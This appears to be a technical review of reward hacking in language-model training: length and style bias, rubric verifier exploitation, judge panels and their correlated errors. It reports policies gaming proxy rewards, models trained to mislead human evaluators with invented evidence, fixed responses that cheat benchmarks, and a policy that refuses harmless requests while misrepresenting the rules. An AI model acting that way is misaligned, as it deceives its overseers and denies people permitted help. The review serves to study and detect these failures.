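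The original preference data favoured length only mildly. Always choosing the longer answer would match the recorded preference in 55.7% of WebGPT comparisons, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. Small imbalances can also affect formatting strongly. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that less than 1% of biased data is enough to bias a reward model significantly. Length bias persisted after 2023, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.533 between length and reward in a reward model trained the standard way.

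### Length-controlled win rates

Retraining a model with a different reward is expensive, and outsiders usually cannot do it, but they can adjust the win rate for length. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

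They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q + φ·tanh(Δ/s) + g))

In this formula, q is the general difference in quality between the two models, and g adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. Δ is the difference in length between the answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ describes how strongly the verdicts depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. Dubois and colleagues set Δ to 0 and averaged the predictions over all instructions to obtain the length-controlled win rate.

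If q = 0.2, φ = 1 and g = 0, the model's predicted chance of winning is 72% on an instruction where its answer is one standard deviation longer. With the length term removed, it is 55%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% with the concise prompt to 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction was less effective for Claude 2.1, whose length-controlled win rate still ranged from 18.2% to 30.3%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

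A language-model judge can agree with human votes without measuring substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found no correlation between such judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A simple regression then attributes every loss to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. The trick raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild constraint on φ reduced the manipulated score to 12.2%. The trick had a much larger effect on a score that averages the separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, which resembles the bucket method. That score rose by 40.8 points, because a few good answers can dominate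 a group with few answers in it.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models with a regression that gives each one a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths, much as reward models do with scores. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) adds four style features to this regression: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives a length feature of about 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

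Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. The regression's estimate of the length effect may then include an advantage that came from the model's reasoning. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary length or formatting at random while keeping the content the same.

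*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested formatting this way, using language models as judges on 30 pairs with identical content. Four of the five judges chose the version with markdown (simple markup for headings, lists and bold text) 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators did so 57% of the time on average. The judges' bias towards formatting was also larger than their bias towards length, so correcting for length alone would miss most of it.

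The size of the correction depends on who votes and what they vote on. *RSI Arena* (2026) compared a model from NVIDIA with models trained by AI systems. The length coefficient was 0.17 in the first stage of voting and 0.39 in the second. In the second stage, the NVIDIA model led a model trained by the AI system Astra by 1,134 points to 1,041 without style control, but trailed by 1,054 to 1,061 when style control was applied. In a short extra round, voters still chose the NVIDIA model in 39 of 65 direct comparisons and the Astra-trained model in 18. The ranking without style control estimates which answers people prefer as written, while the ranking with style control estimates which they would prefer if the style were equal.

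Arena's operators have adjusted the method for such differences. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, they stopped using style control by default on the search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, they added terms for two further biases in votes from a new source. One favoured the model on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

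### Rephrasing the trained answers

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured, but rephrasing the answers changes many features of their wording at once. If the rephrased answers keep the same content but score much lower, the original score depended on wording.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied this control to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained a small Qwen model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with the score from a Skywork process reward model as the only reward. They then rephrased the policy's solutions to the AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics.

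| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%. The other 57% may not have been real improvement, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%. Rephrasing removes only exploits that depend on wording, and a wrong solution that looks elaborate keeps its structure when rephrased.

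The 43% may also be too high, because Tiwari and colleagues report no score for rephrased solutions from the base model. If rephrasing had lowered the base model's score from 0.246 to 0.20, the gain between the two rephrased sets would be 0.272, and the share of the gain lost would be 31%. A full paraphrase control involves rephrasing both models' answers and having someone check that the meaning is unchanged.

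Testing the reward model before training would probably not have revealed the problem. Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the score from a larger Skywork model by only −0.02 on average. The sensitivity to wording appeared in text that a policy had optimised for the reward.

With a different process reward model, the policy collapsed to a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The reward reached 1.0 because the reward model penalises wrong steps, and the sentence contains none. A paraphrase would be just as empty and could well receive the same reward, so detecting this kind of exploit requires checking correctness.

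### When the correction becomes the target

These corrections work best on models whose developers did not optimise for them. A public ranking is an obvious target, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows developers to test several variants of a model before release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores. In April 2025, Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick drew criticism for this kind of optimisation. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

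Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and emotional tone to the regression's original four style features, and the experimental Llama model dropped in rank.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval can also be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a single fixed response, unrelated to any of the instructions, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Adjusting for length does not protect against text that exploits the judge in other ways.

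*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tests a length-corrected score as the training reward. The score came from a critic, a model that predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The critic gave longer solutions lower scores, even among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this length effect at several strengths and trained a policy with each version. Strength is the size of the correction relative to the usual score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. Accuracy figures are for AIME 2026, where the initial policy scored 21.2%.

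| Strength of correction | Change in length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy earned more reward for shorter responses without a correction and for longer responses with the strongest one. Three of the four runs ended below their starting accuracy. AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy between the runs mean little, but the change in length closely followed the strength of the correction. As accuracy declined, the number of times a solution restated its answer rose from 1.8 to 67.9, which tracked the decline better than length did.

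Converting the corrected score to pass or fail removed most of the incentive, because a score above the threshold earned nothing extra. Length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps. The reward still became less accurate. The share of solutions that passed exceeded the share that was correct by at most 1 percentage point at the start and about 5 points by step 300.

Another remedy is to update the reward during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compares a frozen learned reward that depended heavily on length with one that the researchers kept retraining to distinguish the policy's answers from expert ones. The distribution of answer lengths ended up roughly 950 to 990 tokens away from the experts' with the frozen reward, and roughly 130 to 170 tokens away with the updated one. However, an updated reward has no fixed scale, so a rise in the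 training score no longer shows progress even on the proxy.

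## Rubric-graded training checked by a panel of other judges

A rubric splits one overall judgement into separate criteria, so researchers can have other judges grade the same response on every criterion that the verifier credited. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, uses this approach to separate two faults that inflate a rubric score. The verifier may credit criteria that the response does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that a poor response can still meet most of the criteria.

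### The same rubric with different judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four GRPO runs, two on 12,519 medical questions and two on 19,806 science questions. Every question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of machine-written rubrics. In each subject, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Their settings were otherwise the same.

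Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a reference panel. Every 25 steps, they graded the policy's answers to 300 test questions per subject, using the same grading prompt as the verifier. Training never used their grades.

The reward is the weight of the credited criteria divided by the total weight. Let w be a criterion's weight, let v be 1 if the verifier credits it and 0 otherwise, and let p be the same for the panel. The proxy-reference gap for a response is then

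proxy reward − reference score = sum of w(v − p) / sum of w

Criteria on which the verifier and the panel agree add nothing to the gap between their scores. Both scores use the same rubric, so an irrelevant or missing criterion can't create a gap unless the judges also disagree about the response. Wrongly given and wrongly withheld credits cancel out in the sum, so the gap can be small even when there are many errors.

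Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each verifier with the panel's majority vote on the base model's answers to 1,000 questions per subject.

| Verifier | Subject | Agreement | Only the verifier credits | Only the panel credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
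| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all criteria, since each row adds up to 100% (apart from rounding). The paper calls them false-positive and false-negative rates, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the weak verifier's figures in those terms. The chance that a verifier credits an unmet criterion is higher than the false-positive column shows, because it is calculated over the unmet criteria only.

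### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues look only at criteria that the verifier credits at one checkpoint but did not credit at the previous one, to focus on what training adds to the verifier's initial mistakes. The exploitation rate is the share of these newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges reject.

Here is an invented example for an answer about a sprained ankle.

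| Criterion | Weight | Verifier at step 100 | Verifier at step 125 | Panel judges who accept at step 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest | 3 | Credited | Credited | 3 of 3 |
| Names two signs of a fracture | 5 | Not credited | Credited | 0 of 3 |
| Says how long to apply ice | 3 | Not credited | Credited | 3 of 3 |
| Explains when to start walking again | 2 | Not credited | Credited | 1 of 3 |
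| Mentions a compression bandage | 2 | Not credited | Not credited | 0 of 3 |

The reward rises from 20% to 87%. The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. The one about fractures, which has a weight of 5, is the only one that all three judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 50%. If two rejections were enough, the criterion about walking would also count, and the rate would be 70%.

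In the actual runs with the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. With larger policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under the weak verifier also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

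The 7-billion-parameter policy also improved. In the medical run with the weak verifier, its reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The exploitation rate can rise just because real improvement slows. If each interval brings 40 wrong credits while correct credits fall from 60 to 20, the rate rises from 40% to 67%.

The level of the rate is harder to interpret than its rise. Because the policy samples its answers, some criteria gain or lose credit by chance, so the verifier's ordinary mistakes show up among the new credits. Mahmoud and colleagues take the strong verifier's flat rate as a sign that some exploitation remained, but ordinary mistakes could account for most of that rate. Before training, the base model's medical answers met criteria worth about 29% of the rubric weight. The strong verifier missed 3.2% of the weight and wrongly credited another 4.8%,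 so it credited about 31% in total, and roughly 16% of that credit was wrong.

Across the four runs, the verifiers gave 53,447 credits that were wrong by the panel's standard. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to describe and sort these errors. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the verifier gave credit for something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The grading prompt allowed credit only if the response met every part of a criterion. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were similar for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of what the verifiers already tended to accept, rather than a new kind of exploit.

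### Checking the panel against experts

The exploitation rate counts a verifier's credit as wrong only if every judge on the panel rejects it, so Mahmoud and colleagues describe it as a lower bound on the rate of wrong credits. The bound holds only if those unanimous rejections are correct, which is not guaranteed.

They tested this on about 3,200 criteria per subject that medical and science experts had marked as met or unmet. They measured agreement with the experts using macro-F1, which weights the met and unmet classes equally and is 100 for a perfect match.

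| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak verifier | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| Strong verifier | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel judges | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so the panel's rejections are weak evidence that the strong verifier made errors. The evidence against the weak verifier is stronger, because it agreed less with the experts and its exploitation rate rose during training.

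The experts had graded answers from GPT-4 models, so the test does not show how accurate the panel is on text from a heavily optimised policy. Judges from different companies can also share errors. In this experiment, OpenAI made one of the three panel judges and both of the training verifiers.

### HealthBench as an outside check

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on both new questions and new criteria, using 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 was the grader.

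| Step | Trained with the weak verifier | Trained with the strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then declined, while the other policy levelled off after step 350. According to the paper's text, the weak-verifier policy had lost 25% of its gain by step 450, but the scores in the paper's table give 19% (1.5 of 7.8 points). Measuring the decline from the highest of ten checkpoints also exaggerates it, though all five later checkpoints scored below that peak.

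Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a different policy and reference judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a difficult subset of HealthBench. The score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, the score Claude gave fell 22 points from its peak.

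Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in either judge would shift that judge's whole curve up or down, so it could not make one curve fall while the other rises. They acknowledge that a bias that changes as the answers change could.

Their remedy is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step. With about half of the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter policy's late-training score from Claude improved by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. However, two medical runs of a smaller model with the same settings averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, so small effects from single runs should be treated with caution. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and their two medical policies ended 3.9 points apart on HealthBench.

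### Choosing a checkpoint without a panel

Using three frontier models to grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues developed the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. It measures how closely the policy's normal behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is given the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds each answer with and without the rubric:

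gap = average over the answers of [log π(y | question) − log π(y | question and rubric)] / length of y

Here π is the policy, y is an answer, and its length is in tokens. The gap is normally negative, because these answers are more probable when the rubric is present. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, a gap of −0.5. If training raises the figure without the rubric to −1.0 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, what it would have written with it.

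Within each of the four main runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the reference score. The gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

For the three policy sizes in medicine with the weak verifier, the checkpoint chosen by the gap had a reference score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. The checkpoint chosen by training reward was 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The differences are small because the reference score mostly levelled off instead of collapsing, which also makes the exact peak uncertain. The paper places the peak for the 7-billion-parameter policy at step 250, but its table of reference scores gives 0.3789 at that step and 0.3792 at step 350.

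The gap could close without any improvement if answers written with the rubric became worse during training. The panel's scores for those answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in the medical run with the weak verifier. Longer answers do not explain the results either, because length increased most with the weak verifier, where the gap stopped closing.

Because the gap is measured against answers that follow the rubric, it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. In the runs with the strong verifier, the gap kept shrinking until the final checkpoint, even though the panel judges preferred the base model's answers when they graded without the rubric.

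### When the rubric is at fault

The same three judges also compared the final medical policy trained with the strong verifier against its base model on 500 questions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when judging without it. On 432 questions, a majority of judges picked a winner both times. The majority switched from the trained model to the base model when judging without the rubric on 304 of these questions, and switched the other way on only 8.

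The judges who worked without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Because the judges were the same in both comparisons, the reversal must come from the grading instructions. Mahmoud and colleagues trace it to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained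 more false claims, but mainly because they contained more claims overall. Satisfying more of the inclusion criteria had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were false.

A medical rubric that Yang and colleagues reproduce from RubricHub shows how this can happen. The question is about the usual age range for nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in small children. One criterion requires the answer to stay focused on the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical synonyms, each used at least twice. Even a verifier that applied this rubric perfectly would reward an answer much longer than the question needs.

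More accurate verification reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak verifier and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The prompt for the judges without a rubric included conciseness as one of five qualities and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. This may account for part of their preference for the base model. On HealthBench questions, where training lengthened the answers less, these judges preferred the base model on only 57% of the questions with a clear majority in both comparisons. A blind comparison by doctors would show more reliably which answers are better.

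HealthBench's own scoring largely did not detect this fault. The trained model's score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, while its overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Like the training rubrics, HealthBench's rubrics give most of their weight (about three quarters) to including content, so using new questions and a new grader did not remove the shared bias.

Mahmoud and colleagues observed only a correlation between the makeup of the rubrics and the decline in quality. To test whether rubrics cause exploitation, researchers can keep the same judge and change the rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes such a test with adversarial answers. A generic rubric that favoured decisive, well-cited answers allowed exploits in 64% of cases, while one based on each task's definition of honest behaviour allowed none in 45 cases. Seven of eleven machine-generated rubrics did no better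 than the generic one, probably because an attacker can learn from detailed criteria which claims to make. The test used a single draw per task and involved no training, so it shows that the rubrics were exploitable but not how soon a policy would learn to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing such defects before training.

### Injecting a known bias

In the Scale AI experiment, the verifier's weaknesses were natural and mixed together, so nobody knew in advance which one the policy would exploit or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bias of their own:

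reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

One judge gives the rubric score. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. They tested four biases on each dataset, for a total of eight runs. The biases favoured particular words, a friendly closing tone, a fixed format, or praise of the answer itself.

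The average difference between the reward and the rubric score is exactly half the share of answers that receive the bonus, so the difference tracks exploitation of the injected bias even if the first judge makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues defined the onset as the first step where both this difference and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers exceeded thresholds. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the difference and from 15% to 30% for the frequency. The table gives the most common onset, with the full range in brackets.

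| Dataset | Bias | Onset in steps | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | None | – |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | None | – |

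The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Within each dataset, a lower ratio went with a later onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature sooner when it already tends to accompany good answers. On HealthBench, raising the bonus for particular words from 0.3 to 1.0 also made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70.

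Six onsets from one small policy cannot establish a general rule. Gupta and Joshi list both this study and the Scale AI one among results that rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Onset is also defined by how common a feature is rather than how much it has increased, so a feature that was common from the start can cross the thresholds early. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) count only the increase since step 0. They could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first from how often the policy already produced the flawed answer and how often the judge accepted it.

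The bias lowered HealthBench scores relative to a control run without the bonus. The base model scored 42.8, and the control run reached 47.4. The run that rewarded self-praise ended at 36.1, below the base model, while the runs that rewarded particular words or a friendly tone ended at 44.4 and 43.2. To check the rubric judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 evaluation steps. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

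Known onsets can also be used to test automatic monitors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searched the training logs without access to the separate rubric scores or bonuses. It detected exploitation in all six affected runs, and its estimates of the onset were off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined 16 evenly spaced steps one at a time missed exploitation in three of the six. The test excluded the two runs without exploitation, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate.

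## When the held-out judges are misled too

A second opinion fails when it shares the weakness that training exploited, as HealthBench's rubrics did. Human evaluators seem the natural last resort, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training can mislead them too. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### Human approval checked against known answers

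The experiment used two tasks with known answers. In reading comprehension, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In programming, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models against automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments for that task and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. This reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

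Then 35 experienced readers judged the answers, with access to the passage and three minutes per answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, spending up to ten minutes on each, and could write and run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions. The evaluators did not know which model had written an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts.

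| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Evaluators' false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false-positive rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, so a different mix of questions cannot explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

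Without known answers, the researchers would have seen only the rise in approval, which follows this formula:

approval = accuracy × share of correct answers accepted + (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted

Suppose that half the answers are correct and that evaluators accept 70% of the correct ones. If the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 65%, the overall approval rate rises from 55% to 67.5%. The approval rate would rise by the same amount if accuracy increased from 50% to 92% and the evaluators still accepted 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones.

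Two checks suggest that the reward caused the effect. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, accuracy rose and false positives increased much less. The evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. The trained model's wrong arguments were more consistent and used invented or selective evidence more convincingly. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed simple tests.

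### Missing information in the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and found that it had cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models saw no passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to give answers that sounded right. The code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

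Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but switched to a newer base model, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, and prompted the policy to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. The original researchers told them they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work without all the facts.

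The re-examination did not repeat the human study, and it retrained models in only one of the three settings. The 2024 result is still good evidence that human approval can rise without any gain in correctness, but weak evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect, because a policy that can read the passage has an easier way to earn reward. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in another setting. After RLHF, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more common.

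### A gold judge that the policy learned to fool

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the gold-model design with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on the scores, from 0 to 9, that it gave to answers. Some small judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote an analysis, which they learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training a policy, and the gold judge scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

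Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached the maximum reward while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both the reward and the gold score rose, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps. Someone looking only at the proxy-reference gap would conclude that these policies had improved.

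The researchers then read more than 100 answers from one of them, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused harmless requests, then added text that misrepresented what was allowed and praised the refusal. The gold judge still gave these answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target this pattern.

The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on its hard prompts. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark with different prompts, on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and 86.8%. It also relied on text that misled the judge. Policies trained from two other starting models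 did less well on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on what the policy happens to learn.

Testing the small judges beforehand would not have predicted any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge's reasoning led to ordinary reward hacking, which the gold judge detected. Imitation may therefore have passed the gold judge's weaknesses on to the training judge, so that an exploit for one worked on the other. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it cannot fully explain the result, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled and had no part in training the judges.

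### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' errors. The correlation is 1 if the two judges fail on exactly the same questions and 0 if their failures are unrelated.

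The number of effective votes follows from the variance of an average. If each of n judges has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent judges, it is σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli uses this definition, with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs of judges. Nine judges are worth two votes when 1 + 8ρ equals 4.5, which makes ρ about 0.44. Kohli measured that correlation on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, where the panel was worth 1.99 votes. On the main dataset, the correlation was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes.

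As a panel grows, its number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.391, a panel of any size would have at most 2.6 effective votes, and a panel of three, like the one in the rubric experiment, would have about 1.7.

The nine judges' majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Questions that are hard for everyone explain only a little of the correlation between judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions on which humans disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

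These figures come from judges reading ordinary material. Training rewards a policy for finding answers that the judges get wrong together, so a panel may be even less useful by the end of a run.

### Judges from other model families

Choosing judges from different developers did little to make errors independent in Kohli's panel. The judges' errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes. More sophisticated weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested such weighting in reinforcement learning.

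Model family made more difference in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check labels for e-commerce products. The correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. The panel was still equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed every individual judge.

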